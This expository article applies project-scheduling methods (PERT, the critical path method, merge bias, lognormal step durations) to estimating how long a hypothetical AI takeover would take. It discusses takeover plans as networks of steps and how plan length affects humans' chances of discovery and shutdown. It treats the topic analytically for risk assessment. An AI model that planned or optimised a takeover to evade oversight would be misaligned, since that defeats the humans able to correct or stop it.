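# Uncertain step durations, merge bias and schedule risk in estimates of how long an AI takeover would take

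## What a takeover timeline estimates, and how a plan is drawn as a network of steps

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which one or more artificial intelligence systems seize control of a society, or of the whole world, in a way that humans cannot undo. Writers on AI risk disagree about how likely a takeover is and whether it would happen suddenly or through a slow build-up of influence. Many of them also estimate how long it would take, in months or years. They imagine a plan that an AI system might follow, divide it into steps, guess how long each step would take, and add up the guesses.

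The length of a takeover matters because humans can act while the plan is under way. A plan that needs three weeks leaves little time for anyone to notice it, agree on what they are seeing and shut the system down. A plan that needs three years has to survive audits, staff changes and hardware replacement, and the developer may have replaced the system with a newer one by then. Duration therefore affects how much monitoring can achieve and whether an attempt would be worthwhile for a system that pursued control. The term "AI timelines" usually refers to a separate question, which is when AI systems of a given ability will exist.

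From here on, takeover duration means the time from when an AI system starts acting on a plan to seize control until humans can no longer reverse the result. It excludes the years of work that produced the system, any period in which the system could act but does not, and whatever happens after the point of no return. It includes preparation within the plan, so if the plan opens with six months of research, those six months count even if nobody outside could see anything happening.

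The start and end of a takeover are both hard to observe, and the end is harder. Humans might lose the ability to reverse the result months before they find out, or might look beaten and then recover. The U.S. Navy's *Program Evaluation Research Task Summary Report Phase 1* (1958), which sets out a way of scheduling the development of the Polaris submarine-launched missile, criticises the programme's existing milestones for using words like "evaluate" and "test", which gave contractors wide latitude in deciding when they had met one. The new method used only events that people can recognise at the instant they occur. Nobody has such an event for the end of a takeover, so two people who agree about every step can still give estimates months apart, if one counts the takeover as complete when the AI system holds some decisive resource and the other when the last serious effort to win that resource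 back has failed.

### Steps, branches and the critical path

Adding up the durations of a plan's steps gives the right total only if the steps happen one at a time. To handle steps that overlap, schedulers draw the plan as a network. Each step (an "activity" in scheduling texts) is one piece of work whose duration nobody knows in advance. A step's predecessors are the steps that must finish before it can start. A branch is a chain of steps that runs in parallel with other chains, and a merge point is where several branches must all finish before the next step can start.

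Kelley and Walker (1959), in *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling*, built such diagrams by drawing an arrow for each job. To place each arrow, they asked what comes immediately before that job, what comes immediately after it, and what can go on at the same time. They reported handling projects of up to 1,600 jobs in this way.

A plan with four steps can show the calculation. Step A takes 30 days and has no predecessor. Steps B and C can both start as soon as A ends; B takes 60 days and C takes 40. Step D takes 20 days and needs both B and C, so the plan has a merge point just before D.

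The calculation goes through the network twice. The first pass runs forwards and gives each step the earliest start its predecessors allow:

earliest start of a step = the largest of its predecessors' earliest finishes

A finishes on day 30, B on day 90 and C on day 70. D has to wait for the later of B and C, so it starts on day 90 and the plan ends on day 110. The second pass runs backwards from day 110 and finds how late each step could finish without moving that date:

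latest finish of a step = the smallest of its successors' latest starts

The gap between a step's earliest and latest start is its float, the time by which it can slip before it delays the plan.

| Step | Predecessors | Duration (days) | Earliest start | Latest start | Float |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | A | 60 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| C | A | 40 | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| D | B and C | 20 | 90 | 90 | 0 |

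The steps without float form the chain A, B, D. This is the critical path, the chain that takes longest and so sets the duration of the plan. It takes 110 days, while the durations of all four steps add up to 150.

Changing the duration of a step does not always move the end date by the same amount. If C takes 55 days instead of 40, the end date stays the same, because C had 20 days to spare. If C takes 65, it finishes on day 95, the critical path now runs through C, and the plan ends five days late. Cutting B from 60 days to 30 saves only 20 days, because D then has to wait for C. Anyone who argues that an AI system could do one part of a plan very fast has to check whether that part was on the critical path, and whether it still is after the speed-up.

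Waiting belongs in the network as a step, even though it does not look like work. If a project cannot start for five weeks, the U.S. Navy puts a five-week activity with no variance at the start of its network. The Navy also insists that the diagram include every administrative delay, because otherwise the computed dates are the earliest at which events could happen, and people want to know when they will happen. Kelley and Walker likewise count deliveries and authorisations as jobs, and they put two jobs in sequence when one would make the other dangerous, even if a crew could technically do them together. An imagined takeover plan that depends on a shipment or a yearly event includes waits of this kind, which are easy to leave out.

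The network cannot contain loops, because no event can come before itself. When three pieces of work each need the others' results before they can finish, the Navy's planners either treat them as one activity or split each into a part before a joint coordinating step and a part after it.

### PERT and the critical path method

Two groups independently developed this kind of analysis at nearly the same time. Morgan Walker began working on the scheduling problem at the chemical company du Pont around Christmas 1956, and James Kelley, a mathematician at the computer maker Remington Rand Univac, joined him in January. Their first test case was a small mixing and packaging plant, which they drew as a network of 61 jobs and scheduled on a UNIVAC I computer by the end of July 1957. Kelley, Walker and Sayer (1989) recall in *The origins of CPM* that they called the longest chain the "main chain"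 and that the other group came up with "critical path". Du Pont's technique became known as the critical path method, or CPM.

The rival team worked for the Special Projects Office, the part of the US Navy in charge of the Polaris missile. Its project began on 27 January 1958, with staff from that office, the consultants Booz, Allen & Hamilton and Lockheed's missile division. The first report came out that July. Malcolm, Roseboom, C. E. Clark of Booz Allen and Willard Fazar of the Special Projects Office then published a journal article, *Application of a Technique for Research and Development Program Evaluation* (1959). The team called its technique PERT, which first stood for Program Evaluation Research Task and later for Program Evaluation and Review Technique.

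*M-PERT* (Ballesteros-Pérez, 2017) describes PERT as having two stages. Planners first collect an optimistic, a most likely and a pessimistic duration for each step from someone who knows the work, and convert these into a mean and a standard deviation. They then find the critical path, add up the means along it to get the plan's expected duration, and add up the variances (the squares of the standard deviations) to get its spread. Ballesteros-Pérez complains that many engineers think PERT is only the first stage, but the second stage gives the result for the whole plan, which is a probability.

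In the Navy's worked example, the final event is expected in week 92, with a variance of 38, or a standard deviation of about six weeks. It was scheduled for week 82. Treating the finishing date as normally distributed, the Navy estimated a 5 per cent chance of meeting the schedule, which it could not have calculated from a single duration for each step.

The method carries forward only the branch with the longest expected time at each merge point. Its designers admitted that this makes the expected dates too early, an effect that later writers named merge bias.

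CPM also gives each job a range of durations, but the range reflects management's options rather than uncertainty. Each job in Kelley and Walker's model has a "normal" duration, at which it costs least, and a shorter "crash" duration, which management can achieve by paying for more workers or equipment. The computer finds the cheapest schedule for each possible completion date, and once management has chosen a schedule, the durations are fixed. Kelley and Walker sketched a version with random durations but set it aside because they could not find a meaningful and computable measure of how critical a job is when nobody knows which chain will turn out longest. That is why Trietsch and Baker (2011), in *PERT 21*, class CPM as deterministic and PERT as stochastic, meaning that PERT treats durations as random.

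PERT is the closer fit for a takeover plan. The Navy's planners gave three reasons why research and development is hard to schedule by ordinary methods: much of the work is intellectual, there is little similar experience to base estimates on, and unpredictable results keep forcing changes of detail. All three apply to an imagined takeover, especially the lack of experience. The planners also warned that the system can be no better than the human judgements put into it. They thought fine detail helps a little, because an engineer who estimates small pieces of work is less likely to repeat the official schedule. Takeover estimates carry a similar risk, since someone who starts from "about a year" and divides it among the steps will learn nothing by adding them up again.

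None of this shows that PERT forecasts well. It owes much of its fame to the Polaris missile project, but Harvey Sapolsky, in a study of the project that *PERT, Polaris, and the realities of project execution* (Engwall, 2012) calls classical, concluded that PERT had nothing directly to do with the missile's technical success. On his account, the Special Projects Office cultivated the myth because it was useful, and the technical managers stopped resisting once they saw that the admiral wanted the facade of PERT rather than the substance. Trietsch and Baker, who want to repair the method, found no evidence that anyone had ever successfully validated its calculations on field data. Sapolsky's criticism is about PERT as a tool for running a programme, and it doesn't affect the logic of the network. A step that needs three branches still has to wait for the slowest of them. The doubtful parts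 are the numbers that go in and the shortcuts PERT uses to combine them.

### The example plan

The calculations from here on use one invented plan. It begins with a research stage that takes exactly 200 days at human speed, meaning the pace of human researchers. Three branches of physical work then start at the same time, and the timeline ends when the last of them finishes.

Each branch's duration follows a lognormal distribution, a right-skewed distribution of positive numbers whose logarithm is normally distributed. The median is 100 days, so a branch is as likely to take more than 100 days as less. The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, is 1. At first the branches are independent, so a delay in one does not make a delay in another more or less likely.

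The 100 and the 200 are round numbers, not estimates for a real plan. The coefficient of variation has some support, since Trietsch and Baker report values from about 0.37 to above 2 in field data on projects, with a median of about 1. Those were ordinary projects, similar to ones people had done before, which suggests that 1 is not too high for work that nobody has done. Giving the research stage a fixed duration is unrealistic, but it means that any variation in the total comes from the branches.

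Someone making a point estimate (a single figure with no range) would probably add 200 and 100 to get 300 days. The original PERT calculation uses means instead. The mean of a lognormal duration is the median multiplied by the square root of one plus the squared coefficient of variation, here 100 × √2, or about 141 days, so PERT's expected duration is about 341 days. Both figures are too low because they treat the three branches as if there were only one.

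The example also shows the difficulty that stopped Kelley and Walker. The three branches have the same planned duration, so each is critical and none has float. In practice one will be slowest, and beforehand each has a one-in-three chance of being the slowest. Suppose they turn out to take 70, 110 and 190 days. The plan then takes 390 days, and the first two branches had 120 and 80 days of float. A planner could not have relied on that float because it could be known only afterwards.

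### Duration and the chance of success

A single number cannot describe both how long a plan takes and whether it works, because a plan that fails has no finishing date to average. The Navy's planners ran into this problem with research activities. They told estimators to leave out "acts of God", which included the failure of any project that every expert had expected to succeed. Where experts disagreed, the pessimistic estimate had to allow time for a failure and a fresh start. As an alternative "deserving serious consideration", they suggested asking for both a time assuming success and a probability of success.

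The example plan follows that alternative and covers only the first number, which is how long the plan takes if it does not fail outright. If a branch goes wrong halfway and someone has to redo it, the repeat counts toward that branch's duration, and the long right tail of the lognormal allows for such delays. Discovery and shutdown, or a step that turns out to be impossible, count toward the other number, the probability that the plan succeeds. That probability may well be small, and a duration of 390 days is no evidence that the plan would work.

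The two numbers affect each other, because a longer plan gives people more time to discover it. Suppose the chance of discovery were 0.2 per cent a day, and that discovery always ended the plan. A run that needed 300 days would finish undiscovered about 55 per cent of the time, and a run that needed 600 days about 30 per cent. Completed takeovers would then be quicker on average than the plan as drawn, since slow runs would more often end in discovery. The durations computed for the example do not include this effect. They are the times the work takes when nothing stops it.

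## How long a single step takes: spread, skew and the most likely value

For a branch of the example plan, the most likely duration (the mode) is 50 days, the median is 100 days and the mean is about 141 days. All three are correct answers to how long the branch takes, and they differ because work can't take less than zero days but has no upper limit, so the long durations stretch much further from the middle than the short ones do.

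PERT's designers knew that the most likely duration of a step is usually shorter than its average. Their method tries to estimate a step's average duration from its most likely one, with as few questions as possible.

### PERT's three estimates

If a is the engineer's optimistic estimate for a step, m the most likely duration and b the pessimistic estimate, PERT's formulas are:

mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6

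standard deviation = (b − a) / 6

The U.S. Navy Special Projects Office defined the optimistic time as one the engineer has practically no hope of beating, and the pessimistic time as one the step might need in one out of a hundred similar cases. Mosaic Projects' white paper *Understanding PERT* gives an example step with optimistic, most likely and pessimistic estimates of 12, 14 and 18 days. The step's mean duration is 14.3 days, with a standard deviation of 1 day.

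The formula for the standard deviation comes from a rule of thumb that a distribution with one peak has a standard deviation of roughly a sixth of its range. The mean took more work. The Navy's planners assumed that durations follow a beta distribution, a family of curves that run between two fixed end points and can have their peak anywhere between them:

f(t) = K (t − a)^α (b − t)^γ

Here K is a constant that makes the area under the curve equal to one. Setting the peak at m and the standard deviation to a sixth of the range determines α and γ, and therefore the mean. Finding α and γ means solving a cubic equation for every step, which was too much work for a plan with thousands of steps. So the planners calculated the mean for five positions of the peak, saw that the results lay close to a straight line, and used that line as the formula.

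| Position of m between a (0) and b (1) | Mean of the beta curve | Mean from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.205 | 0.167 |
| 1/8 | 0.254 | 0.250 |
| 1/4 | 0.323 | 0.333 |
| 3/8 | 0.408 | 0.417 |
| 1/2 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The formula moves the estimate a third of the way from the most likely time towards the midpoint of the range. The planners wondered whether a quarter, a half or a tenth would be better, decided that a third "seems reasonable", and made the ratio adjustable in their computer program. They admitted that they had no evidence for the beta distribution and had chosen it by intuition. Readers of the journal article that followed kept asking where the distribution came from, and Clark (1962) published a letter, *The PERT Model for the Distribution of an Activity Time*, to answer them.

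### Where the formulas break down

The approximation is good near the middle of the table and poor at the top, where the most likely time is close to the optimistic one. Algebra shows that both formulas are exact for only three beta curves, one symmetric and two that are mirror images of each other, with the peak about 15 per cent of the way in from one end. *The Estimation of the Mean and Variance of a “PERT” Activity Time* argues that the usual method implicitly assumes a fixed amount of skew, and proposes a version in which the three estimates determine the skew. *Better Estimation of PERT Activity Time Parameters* offers other three-point formulas that are several orders of magnitude more accurate for beta distributions if the input estimates are accurate.

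Better formulas for the beta distribution would not help with steps whose durations vary more than PERT allows. Dividing PERT's standard deviation by its mean gives a coefficient of variation of (b − a) / (a + 4m + b). This cannot exceed 1, and it equals 1 only if the optimistic time a and the most likely time m are both zero. The branches in the example plan have a coefficient of variation of exactly 1, the most that any three estimates can produce.

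The pessimistic estimate is also very hard to give for such a step. In the example branch, one run in a hundred takes less than 14 days and one in a hundred takes more than 694. If an engineer supplied exactly those figures and the mode of 50, PERT would do fairly well, giving a mean of 151 days (7 per cent too high) and a standard deviation of 113 (20 per cent too low). But few people would name 694 days as the pessimistic time for a job that they expect to take 50. Trietsch and Baker cite a finding by Tversky and Kahneman that the ranges people are 98 per cent sure of contain only about 70 per cent of outcomes. The middle 70 per cent of the example distribution runs from 42 to 237 days. With those as the optimistic and pessimistic times, PERT gives a mean of 80 days and a standard deviation of 32. The estimated mean is now below the true median, and the step looks less than half as variable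 as it is.

Even a correct mean is easy to misread. Mosaic Projects describes PERT's mean as the duration that a step has a 50 per cent chance of meeting, which is true only when the distribution is symmetric. The example branch has about a 66 per cent chance of finishing within its mean of 141 days, because a minority of very long runs raises the mean.

Practitioners still argue about whether to keep PERT. Smith (2026), in *Approaches for estimating activity durations and probabilities*, re-examined the method after a critic proposed replacing it with Monte Carlo simulation, which can draw each step's duration from a skewed distribution and so doesn't need PERT's formulas.

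### What field data show about the spread

The figures Trietsch and Baker report for real projects come mainly from a journal article they wrote with two colleagues, *Modeling activity times by the Parkinson distribution with a lognormal core* (Trietsch, Mazmanyan and colleagues, 2012). They studied the ratio of each step's actual duration to its estimated duration, so its coefficient of variation measures how much uncertainty remains after someone has estimated the step, which is what matters to a planner.

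To check whether the ratios were lognormal, the researchers sorted their logarithms and plotted them against the values expected from a normal sample of the same size. Points close to a straight line indicate a good fit, and the slope of the line estimates the spread. The lognormal distribution was plausible in every test, although some data sets first needed a correction for unrecorded early finishes. The lowest coefficient of variation given earlier, 0.37, came from a residential construction project.

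Trietsch and Baker put the limit of PERT's beta calculation at a coefficient of variation of 0.66, and 80 per cent of the cases they tested exceeded it. The Navy's table helps explain why the limit falls there. If the optimistic time is zero and the most likely time is an eighth of the pessimistic time, the beta curve has a coefficient of variation of 0.66, and the formula for the mean is off by less than 2 per cent. If the most likely time is also zero, the formula is 19 per cent too low.

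There are also theoretical reasons to expect step durations to be roughly lognormal. Baker and Trietsch (2010), in *Research Notes for Appendix A*, point out that a sum of several positive durations cannot be negative, can have any coefficient of variation, and approaches a normal distribution as the number of parts grows. The lognormal meets all three conditions, while most familiar distributions fail one. In their test on a sum of two exponentially distributed durations, the average error was 16 per cent of the mean for a normal approximation and 7 per cent for a lognormal one. A step in a plan usually consists of smaller tasks, so a lognormal can be used whether the plan is detailed or coarse.

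A later test on a larger collection gave weaker support for the lognormal distribution. Colin and Vanhoucke (2015), in *Empirical Perspective on Activity Durations for Project-Management Simulation Studies*, started from 51 real projects, mostly in construction, and kept the 24 that had complete records for individual steps. Only one project passed the test for a lognormal distribution on its raw records. Twelve more passed after corrections for hidden early finishes and, in two cases, for rounding. The other eleven failed every version of the test. The claim that step durations are lognormal is therefore a fair summary of the data sets that Trietsch and his colleagues examined, but too strong as a general law.

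The spreads in this second collection were also somewhat smaller. The figures for the 13 projects that passed convert to a median coefficient of variation of about 0.7. Eleven of these were construction projects. The other two had the smallest spread (0.26, for an IT system for patient transport) and the largest (an enormous value, for a reorganisation in the education sector). A value of 1 may be high for putting up a building, but there are no data on whether it is too high for a takeover plan.

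The gap between the mode and the mean does not depend on step durations being exactly lognormal. An exponential distribution also has a coefficient of variation of 1. With a median of 100 days, it has a mean of 144 days, almost the same as the lognormal's, and a mode of zero.

### Early finishes missing from the records

Project records contain far too many steps that took exactly as long as planned. In one of Colin and Vanhoucke's projects, a commercial development in Belgium worth about 1.5 million euros, the durations of 35 of the 71 steps matched the estimates, while 22 steps ran late and 14 finished early. Workers have little reason to report finishing early, and they may also start later or stretch the work to fill the time. Schedulers call this the Parkinson effect, after Parkinson's law that work expands to fill the time available.

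Baker and Trietsch model the effect in its simplest form as

recorded duration = the larger of the estimate and the true duration

so every early finish turns into an on-time one and late finishes stay as they are. They prove that this raises the mean of the recorded durations and lowers their variance. In the example branch, suppose that the estimate is 100 days and every early finish goes down in the records as 100. Half of the records then show exactly 100 days, the mean rises from 141 to 163 and the coefficient of variation falls from 1 to 0.79. Someone who took the spread from these records without a correction would think the work more predictable than it is.

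The correction has its own problems. It removes all the on-time steps, drops the same proportion of the late ones to restore the balance between early and late steps, and then averages values that are equal only because of rounding. The Belgian project failed the test on the raw records and again without the on-time steps, then passed comfortably after the full correction. By then only 25 of the 71 steps were left, and small samples pass such tests more easily. The standard deviation of the logarithms also changed, from 0.60 in the raw records to 0.86 without the on-time steps and about 0.65 after the full correction. The coefficient of variation for this single project therefore ranges from about 0.7 to just over 1, depending on the treatment of the records.

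If the AI system does the work of a takeover plan itself, the true durations matter more than the recorded ones, because it would have no manager to hide an early finish from. Steps that depend on hired people or suppliers could still lose the time saved by finishing early.

### Five steps in a row

The mode of a lognormal duration, like its mean, follows from the median and the coefficient of variation (cv):

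mode = median / (1 + cv²)

The mean is √(1 + cv²) times the median and (1 + cv²)^1.5 times the mode, where cv is the coefficient of variation. When cv is 1, the mean is 2.83 times the mode.

Suppose a plan has five such steps, one after another, with independent durations. Adding the most likely duration of each step gives 5 × 50 = 250 days, while the expected total is 5 × 141, or about 707 days. Means add up whatever the shape of the distributions, but modes and medians generally do not. The five medians add up to 500 days, but the median of the total is about 640. The most likely total is about 540 days, more than twice the sum of the most likely step durations.

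The table shows the same calculation for the lowest coefficient of variation in Trietsch and Baker's data and for one near the highest. The median of each step stays at 100 days.

| Coefficient of variation | Mode of one step | Mean of one step | Five modes | Five means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.37 | 88 | 107 | 440 | 533 |
| 1 | 50 | 141 | 250 | 707 |
| 2 | 20 | 224 | 100 | 1,118 |

When the steps have a coefficient of variation of 0.37, the expected duration is only 21 per cent above the sum of the most likely durations, an error most people could accept. At 0.7, the median of Colin and Vanhoucke's projects, it is about 80 per cent above. How much the sum understates the length of a plan therefore depends mostly on how variable the steps are, which takeover estimates usually leave out.

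Textbook examples tend to make the problem look negligible. Mosaic Projects works through a four-step chain whose most likely times total 47 days and whose PERT means total about 49. The steps have coefficients of variation between 0.07 and 0.13, a small fraction of the lowest value in Trietsch and Baker's field data.

A longer chain of steps is less likely to finish within the sum of their modes. One example step has about a 20 per cent chance of finishing within its mode of 50 days, and five such steps in sequence have about a 1 per cent chance of finishing within 250. Each extra step adds 91 days to the gap between the sum of the modes and the sum of the means. The spread of the total grows more slowly, because some of the independent delays and early finishes cancel out. Delays with a common cause do not cancel, so they widen the spread, but the mean for five steps stays at 707 days.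 These figures exclude merge points, where waiting for several branches would add more time.

### Why stories add up modes

Someone who writes a takeover scenario usually starts from the present, asks what would most likely happen next, writes it down with a duration, and repeats the process from there. The duration they give is probably close to a mode, because people asked how long they expect something to take tend to picture it going normally. The Navy's planners let interviewers describe the most likely time to engineers as the "time you would expect", but warned that "expected time" could mislead because it also has a statistical meaning.

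Each choice is reasonable on its own. If the steps are independent, 50 days for every step is the most probable single combination of durations, so the writer may have found the most likely story, but its length is not typical. Similarly, if a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, the most likely sequence of ten tosses is ten heads, but that sequence comes up only about 0.6 per cent of the time and the average number of heads is six. There are many more stories in which some step runs late than stories in which none does. Narrative forecasts that move forward one period at a time, such as the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, are open to this error.

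A writer can keep the story and still get a fair estimate of how long it would take by asking how much each step's duration could vary and adding up the mean durations. For a median or a range, they can draw a duration for every step from its distribution, add up the draws, and repeat this a few thousand times.

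## Why parallel branches that must all finish run late: merge bias

The PERT estimate for the example plan is 341 days, but the true average is about 448. The estimate uses the correct average length for each branch, but the plan ends only when the slowest of its three branches ends, and that usually takes longer than the average for a single branch.

When several branches must all finish, their expected joint finish can be later than the longest branch's expected finish. The difference is called merge bias. Suppose two branches each independently take either 50 or 150 days, with equal chances, so that each averages 100. In one of the four equally likely combinations both take 50 days, and in the other three at least one takes 150. The average finish is therefore (50 + 150 + 150 + 150) / 4 = 125 days. When one branch is quick and the other slow, the time saved on the quick one is spent waiting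 for the slow one.

### The expected maximum

The same thing happens with any number of branches and any distributions. If the branches take Y₁, Y₂ and so on up to Yₖ, then

E[max(Y₁, …, Yₖ)] ≥ max(E[Y₁], …, E[Yₖ])

where E stands for the average over all possible runs of the plan. The right-hand side is PERT's answer and the left-hand side is the correct one. To see why the inequality holds, pick the branch with the largest average. In every run, the last finish comes no earlier than that branch's finish, so the average last finish can't be earlier than that branch's average.

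Möhring (2012), in *D. Ray Fulkerson and Project Scheduling*, gives this proof for whole networks, where the Y's are the lengths of all the paths from start to end. He notes that the result is a special case of Jensen's inequality, according to which the average value of a convex function (one whose graph curves upwards) is at least as large as its value at the average input. The maximum is a convex function, which is why Trietsch and Baker call merge bias the "Jensen gap". For the maximum, the two are equal only if one path is the longest in every possible run.

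Möhring notes that the gap can become arbitrarily large as jobs or variance are added. In his example, n parallel jobs each take between 0 and 2 days, with every duration in that range equally likely. Each job averages one day, so the PERT estimate for the project is one day whatever n is. With eight jobs, the chance of finishing within a day is 1 in 256, and the average finish is 1.78 days. The gap in this example stays below one day because no job can take longer than two days, whereas lognormal durations have no maximum.

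### Two branches of equal or unequal length

For two independent branches that follow the same normal distribution, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected finish has a simple formula. The larger of two numbers is their average plus half the difference between them:

max(X, Y) = (X + Y)/2 + |X − Y|/2

The first part averages μ. The difference X − Y follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ√2, and the average size of such a variable, ignoring its sign, is √(2/π) times its standard deviation. Half of that is σ/√π, so

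expected finish = μ + σ/√π ≈ μ + 0.56σ

Branches of unequal length need a longer formula. Clark (1961), in *The Greatest of a Finite Set of Random Variables*, published exact results for any two normal variables and approximations for more than two. Van Slyke (1963), in *Monte Carlo Methods and the PERT Problem*, applied Clark's result to a project with two independent branches:

expected finish = μ₁Φ(α) + μ₂Φ(−α) + aφ(α)

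where a = √(σ₁² + σ₂²) and α = (μ₁ − μ₂)/a. Φ(α) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below α, and here it equals the chance that branch 1 finishes last. φ(α) is the height of the standard normal curve at α. The formula weights each branch's mean by its chance of finishing last and then adds a term for the spread. With equal means and equal spreads it reduces to μ + σ/√π.

The table applies it to two branches, one averaging 100 days and the other 100 days or less, each with a standard deviation of 20 days.

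| Mean of the second branch | Chance that it finishes last | Merge bias (days) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 11.3 |
| 80 | 24% | 4.0 |
| 60 | 8% | 1.0 |
| 40 | 2% | 0.2 |

The bias falls quickly as the branches' expected durations move apart, but a shorter branch still matters if its duration is very uncertain. If the 80-day branch has a standard deviation of 40 days instead of 20, it finishes last a third of the time and adds 9.6 days to the expected finish. This is why Hulett (1996), in *Schedule risk analysis simplified*, advises planners not to include only the longest paths in their networks. A shorter path with more risk can be the one most likely to delay the project, and a planner who leaves it out won't discover this.

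### Chances multiply

Merge bias also lowers the chance of meeting a date. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for the US Congress, and its scheduling guidance treats merge points as a main reason why even a well-built schedule is likely to overrun. GAO's *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation* gives the example of a building that can open only after an electrical test and a plumbing test, each with a 60 per cent chance of finishing on time. Both finish on time in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36 per cent of cases, so the building will probably open late even though each test will probably finish on time. Adding a heating test with the same chance lowers the figure to 22 per cent.

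GAO also describes a far larger merge point in a real schedule, the shipbuilder Northrop Grumman's plan for building the US Coast Guard's third National Security Cutter. In February 2011 the schedule had 3,920 activities left. Company officials worried most about the ship's preliminary delivery, a milestone that had 57 activities leading directly into it and was already five days behind. Nobody had analysed the schedule's risk, because the contract did not require it, and a programme review two months earlier had listed only one risk.

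If 57 independent activities each had a 95 per cent chance of being on time, the chance that all of them were on time would be about 5 per cent. For an even chance, each would need a probability of 98.8 per cent. The real odds were probably better than this, since some of the 57 must have had float and some must have shared earlier work. Even so, 57 managers each reporting that they were 95 per cent sure, which would sound reassuring from any one of them, would have meant almost certain delay.

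Multiplication also gives the exact result for the example plan. If F(t) is the chance that one branch finishes within t days, the chance that n independent branches with the same distribution all finish within t days is

F(t)ⁿ

Each example branch has a 50 per cent chance of finishing within its median of 100 days, so the chance that all three do is 12.5 per cent. The whole plan therefore has a 12.5 per cent chance of finishing within its 300-day point estimate, and a 29 per cent chance of finishing within PERT's 341 days.

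The median finish time of three branches is the t at which F(t)³ is one half, so F(t) is 0.794. A standard normal variable has that chance of falling below 0.82. In the example, the logarithm of each branch's duration has a standard deviation of √(ln 2), or 0.833, so the median is 100 × e^(0.82 × 0.833), or about 198 days. The mean is the integral of 1 − F(t)³ over all positive t. The table gives the results for other numbers of branches.

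| Branches that must all finish | Chance that all finish within 100 days | Median finish (days) | Mean finish (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100 | 141 |
| 2 | 25% | 157 | 204 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 198 | 248 |
| 5 | 3% | 256 | 310 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 348 | 409 |

With the research stage added, the three-branch plan has a median of 398 days and a mean of 448. It has a one-in-ten chance of taking more than about 654 days, over twice the naive estimate of 300. Each further branch adds less time than the one before, but going from one branch to ten still multiplies the median by three and a half, even though no single piece of work gets slower.

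### What makes the bias large or small

GAO lists three things that drive merge bias: the risk on each branch, the float before the merge point and the number of branches. The next table varies the risk, using the same coefficients of variation as the earlier table of five sequential steps, and keeps three branches with a median of 100 days each.

| Coefficient of variation | Mean of one branch | Median finish of three | Mean finish of three |
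|---|---|---|---|
| 0.37 | 107 | 134 | 140 |
| 1 | 141 | 198 | 248 |
| 2 | 224 | 283 | 475 |

Merging adds about 34 days to the mean for the most predictable kind of work and about 250 days for the least predictable. It would add nothing if the branches had no spread.

A branch has to be much shorter than the others before it stops mattering, at least when durations vary this much. Suppose one branch of the example plan, with a median of 100 days, runs in parallel with a second whose median is 50 days and whose coefficient of variation is also 1. The shorter branch has 50 days of float on paper, but it still raises the expected finish from 141 to 160 days. If its median were 25 days, it would add about four days. Similarly, GAO's *Path Convergence* says that converging branches in real schedules may not be an immediate problem if many of them have a lot of float, but that several branches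 that all determine the date are a reason to re-examine the plan.

The same guidance warns that schedulers often tie activities to a milestone when they are only marginally related to it. An imagined takeover plan can have this fault too. If the writer lists five things that the AI system "would need" and the plan would in fact work with three, the merge point is smaller than it looks. (If any one of several branches would be enough, the plan waits for the fastest, and extra branches shorten it.)

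The delay also depends on how often the branches have to wait for each other. Suppose each of the three example branches has two steps, and every step has a median of 100 days and a coefficient of variation of 1. If the branches run independently to the end, the last one finishes after roughly 445 days on average. If all three first steps must finish before any second step can start, the plan has two merge points. Each of the two stages then takes 248 days on average, for a total of 496 days. The extra merge point alone adds about 50 days.

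Good planning can increase the bias. A planner who wants to finish sooner moves people and money from the short branches to the longest, as du Pont's critical path method was designed to do, and stops when several branches are equally long. This plan has the shortest calculated duration, but that duration is most misleading when there is no float. An AI system optimising a plan for speed would have the same problem unless it took the variation into account. A takeover story in which everything becomes ready at the same moment describes such a plan.

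All these figures assume independent branches. Delays that affect several branches together make the bias smaller, because the branches then tend to be late in the same runs.

### Early studies

Ray Fulkerson, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, was among the first to recognise the problem. He published a better estimate in *Expected Critical Path Lengths in PERT Networks* (1962). His method works through the network from the start and calculates, at each merge point, the expected maximum over the branches that meet there. It treats everything before the last step of each branch as if it took exactly its expected time.

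Suppose two branches each consist of two steps, and each step averages 50 days with a standard deviation of 20. PERT gives an expected finish time of 100 days for both branches. Fulkerson's method, which accounts for variation only in the last steps, gives 111.3. With normal durations the true answer is 116.0, because the earlier steps vary as well. Fulkerson's estimate is never worse than PERT's and never too high. Two later papers, *On the Expected Duration of PERT Type Networks* (1967) and *Another Estimate of Expected Critical Path Length in PERT Networks* (1970), offered closer estimates that are also never too high.

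Fulkerson did not consider PERT's popularity strong evidence of its merit. In a follow-up report that Möhring quotes, he wrote that PERT had been the subject of "much hard-sell advertising and exaggerated claims".

Estimates of how much merge bias matters in practice differed widely. Kenneth MacCrimmon and C. A. Ryavec, also at RAND, examined PERT's assumptions one by one in *An Analytical Study of the PERT Assumptions* (1964). According to Sullivan and Hayya (1978), in *Alternatives to PERT for stochastic network analysis*, they concluded that the errors could reach 33 per cent for the expected time and 17 per cent for the standard deviation in extreme cases, but would stay below 5 or 10 per cent in realistic ones. These figures may not measure merge bias. The study treated single steps and the network separately, and the percentages may describe how badly PERT's formulas can misjudge one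 step. Hulett (2000), in *Project schedule risk analysis*, thinks MacCrimmon and Ryavec did not fully understand what happens at a merge point, although they saw that PERT ignored every branch except the longest.

Klingel's *Bias in Pert Project Completion Time Calculations for a Real Network* (1966) reported a real project in which the bias was very large. PERT gave the manager a very good chance of finishing on time when the actual chance was very poor. Klingel traced this to several parallel paths with similar mean durations and large variances.

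Hartley and Wortham published *A Statistical Theory for PERT Critical Path Analysis* in the same year. According to Sullivan and Hayya, it contains an example in which PERT's expected time is too low by 172 per cent. That percentage must be relative to PERT's own figure, since an estimate can't be more than 100 per cent below the true value, so the true expected time would be about 2.7 times PERT's.

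More recent comparisons fall between these extremes. *Project Makespan Estimation* (Naldi and Flamini, 2017) cites a test by Yao and Chu in which PERT's estimate of the mean was off by an average of 24 per cent across 20 networks of 135 activities each. Hulett took a five-activity chain that another writer had used to teach PERT and put three copies of it in parallel. The ordinary critical path calculation gives 17 days, PERT gives 21, and the simulated average for all three copies to finish is 24. Each copy had about a 45 per cent chance of finishing by PERT's date, but the chance that all three would was about 10 per cent.

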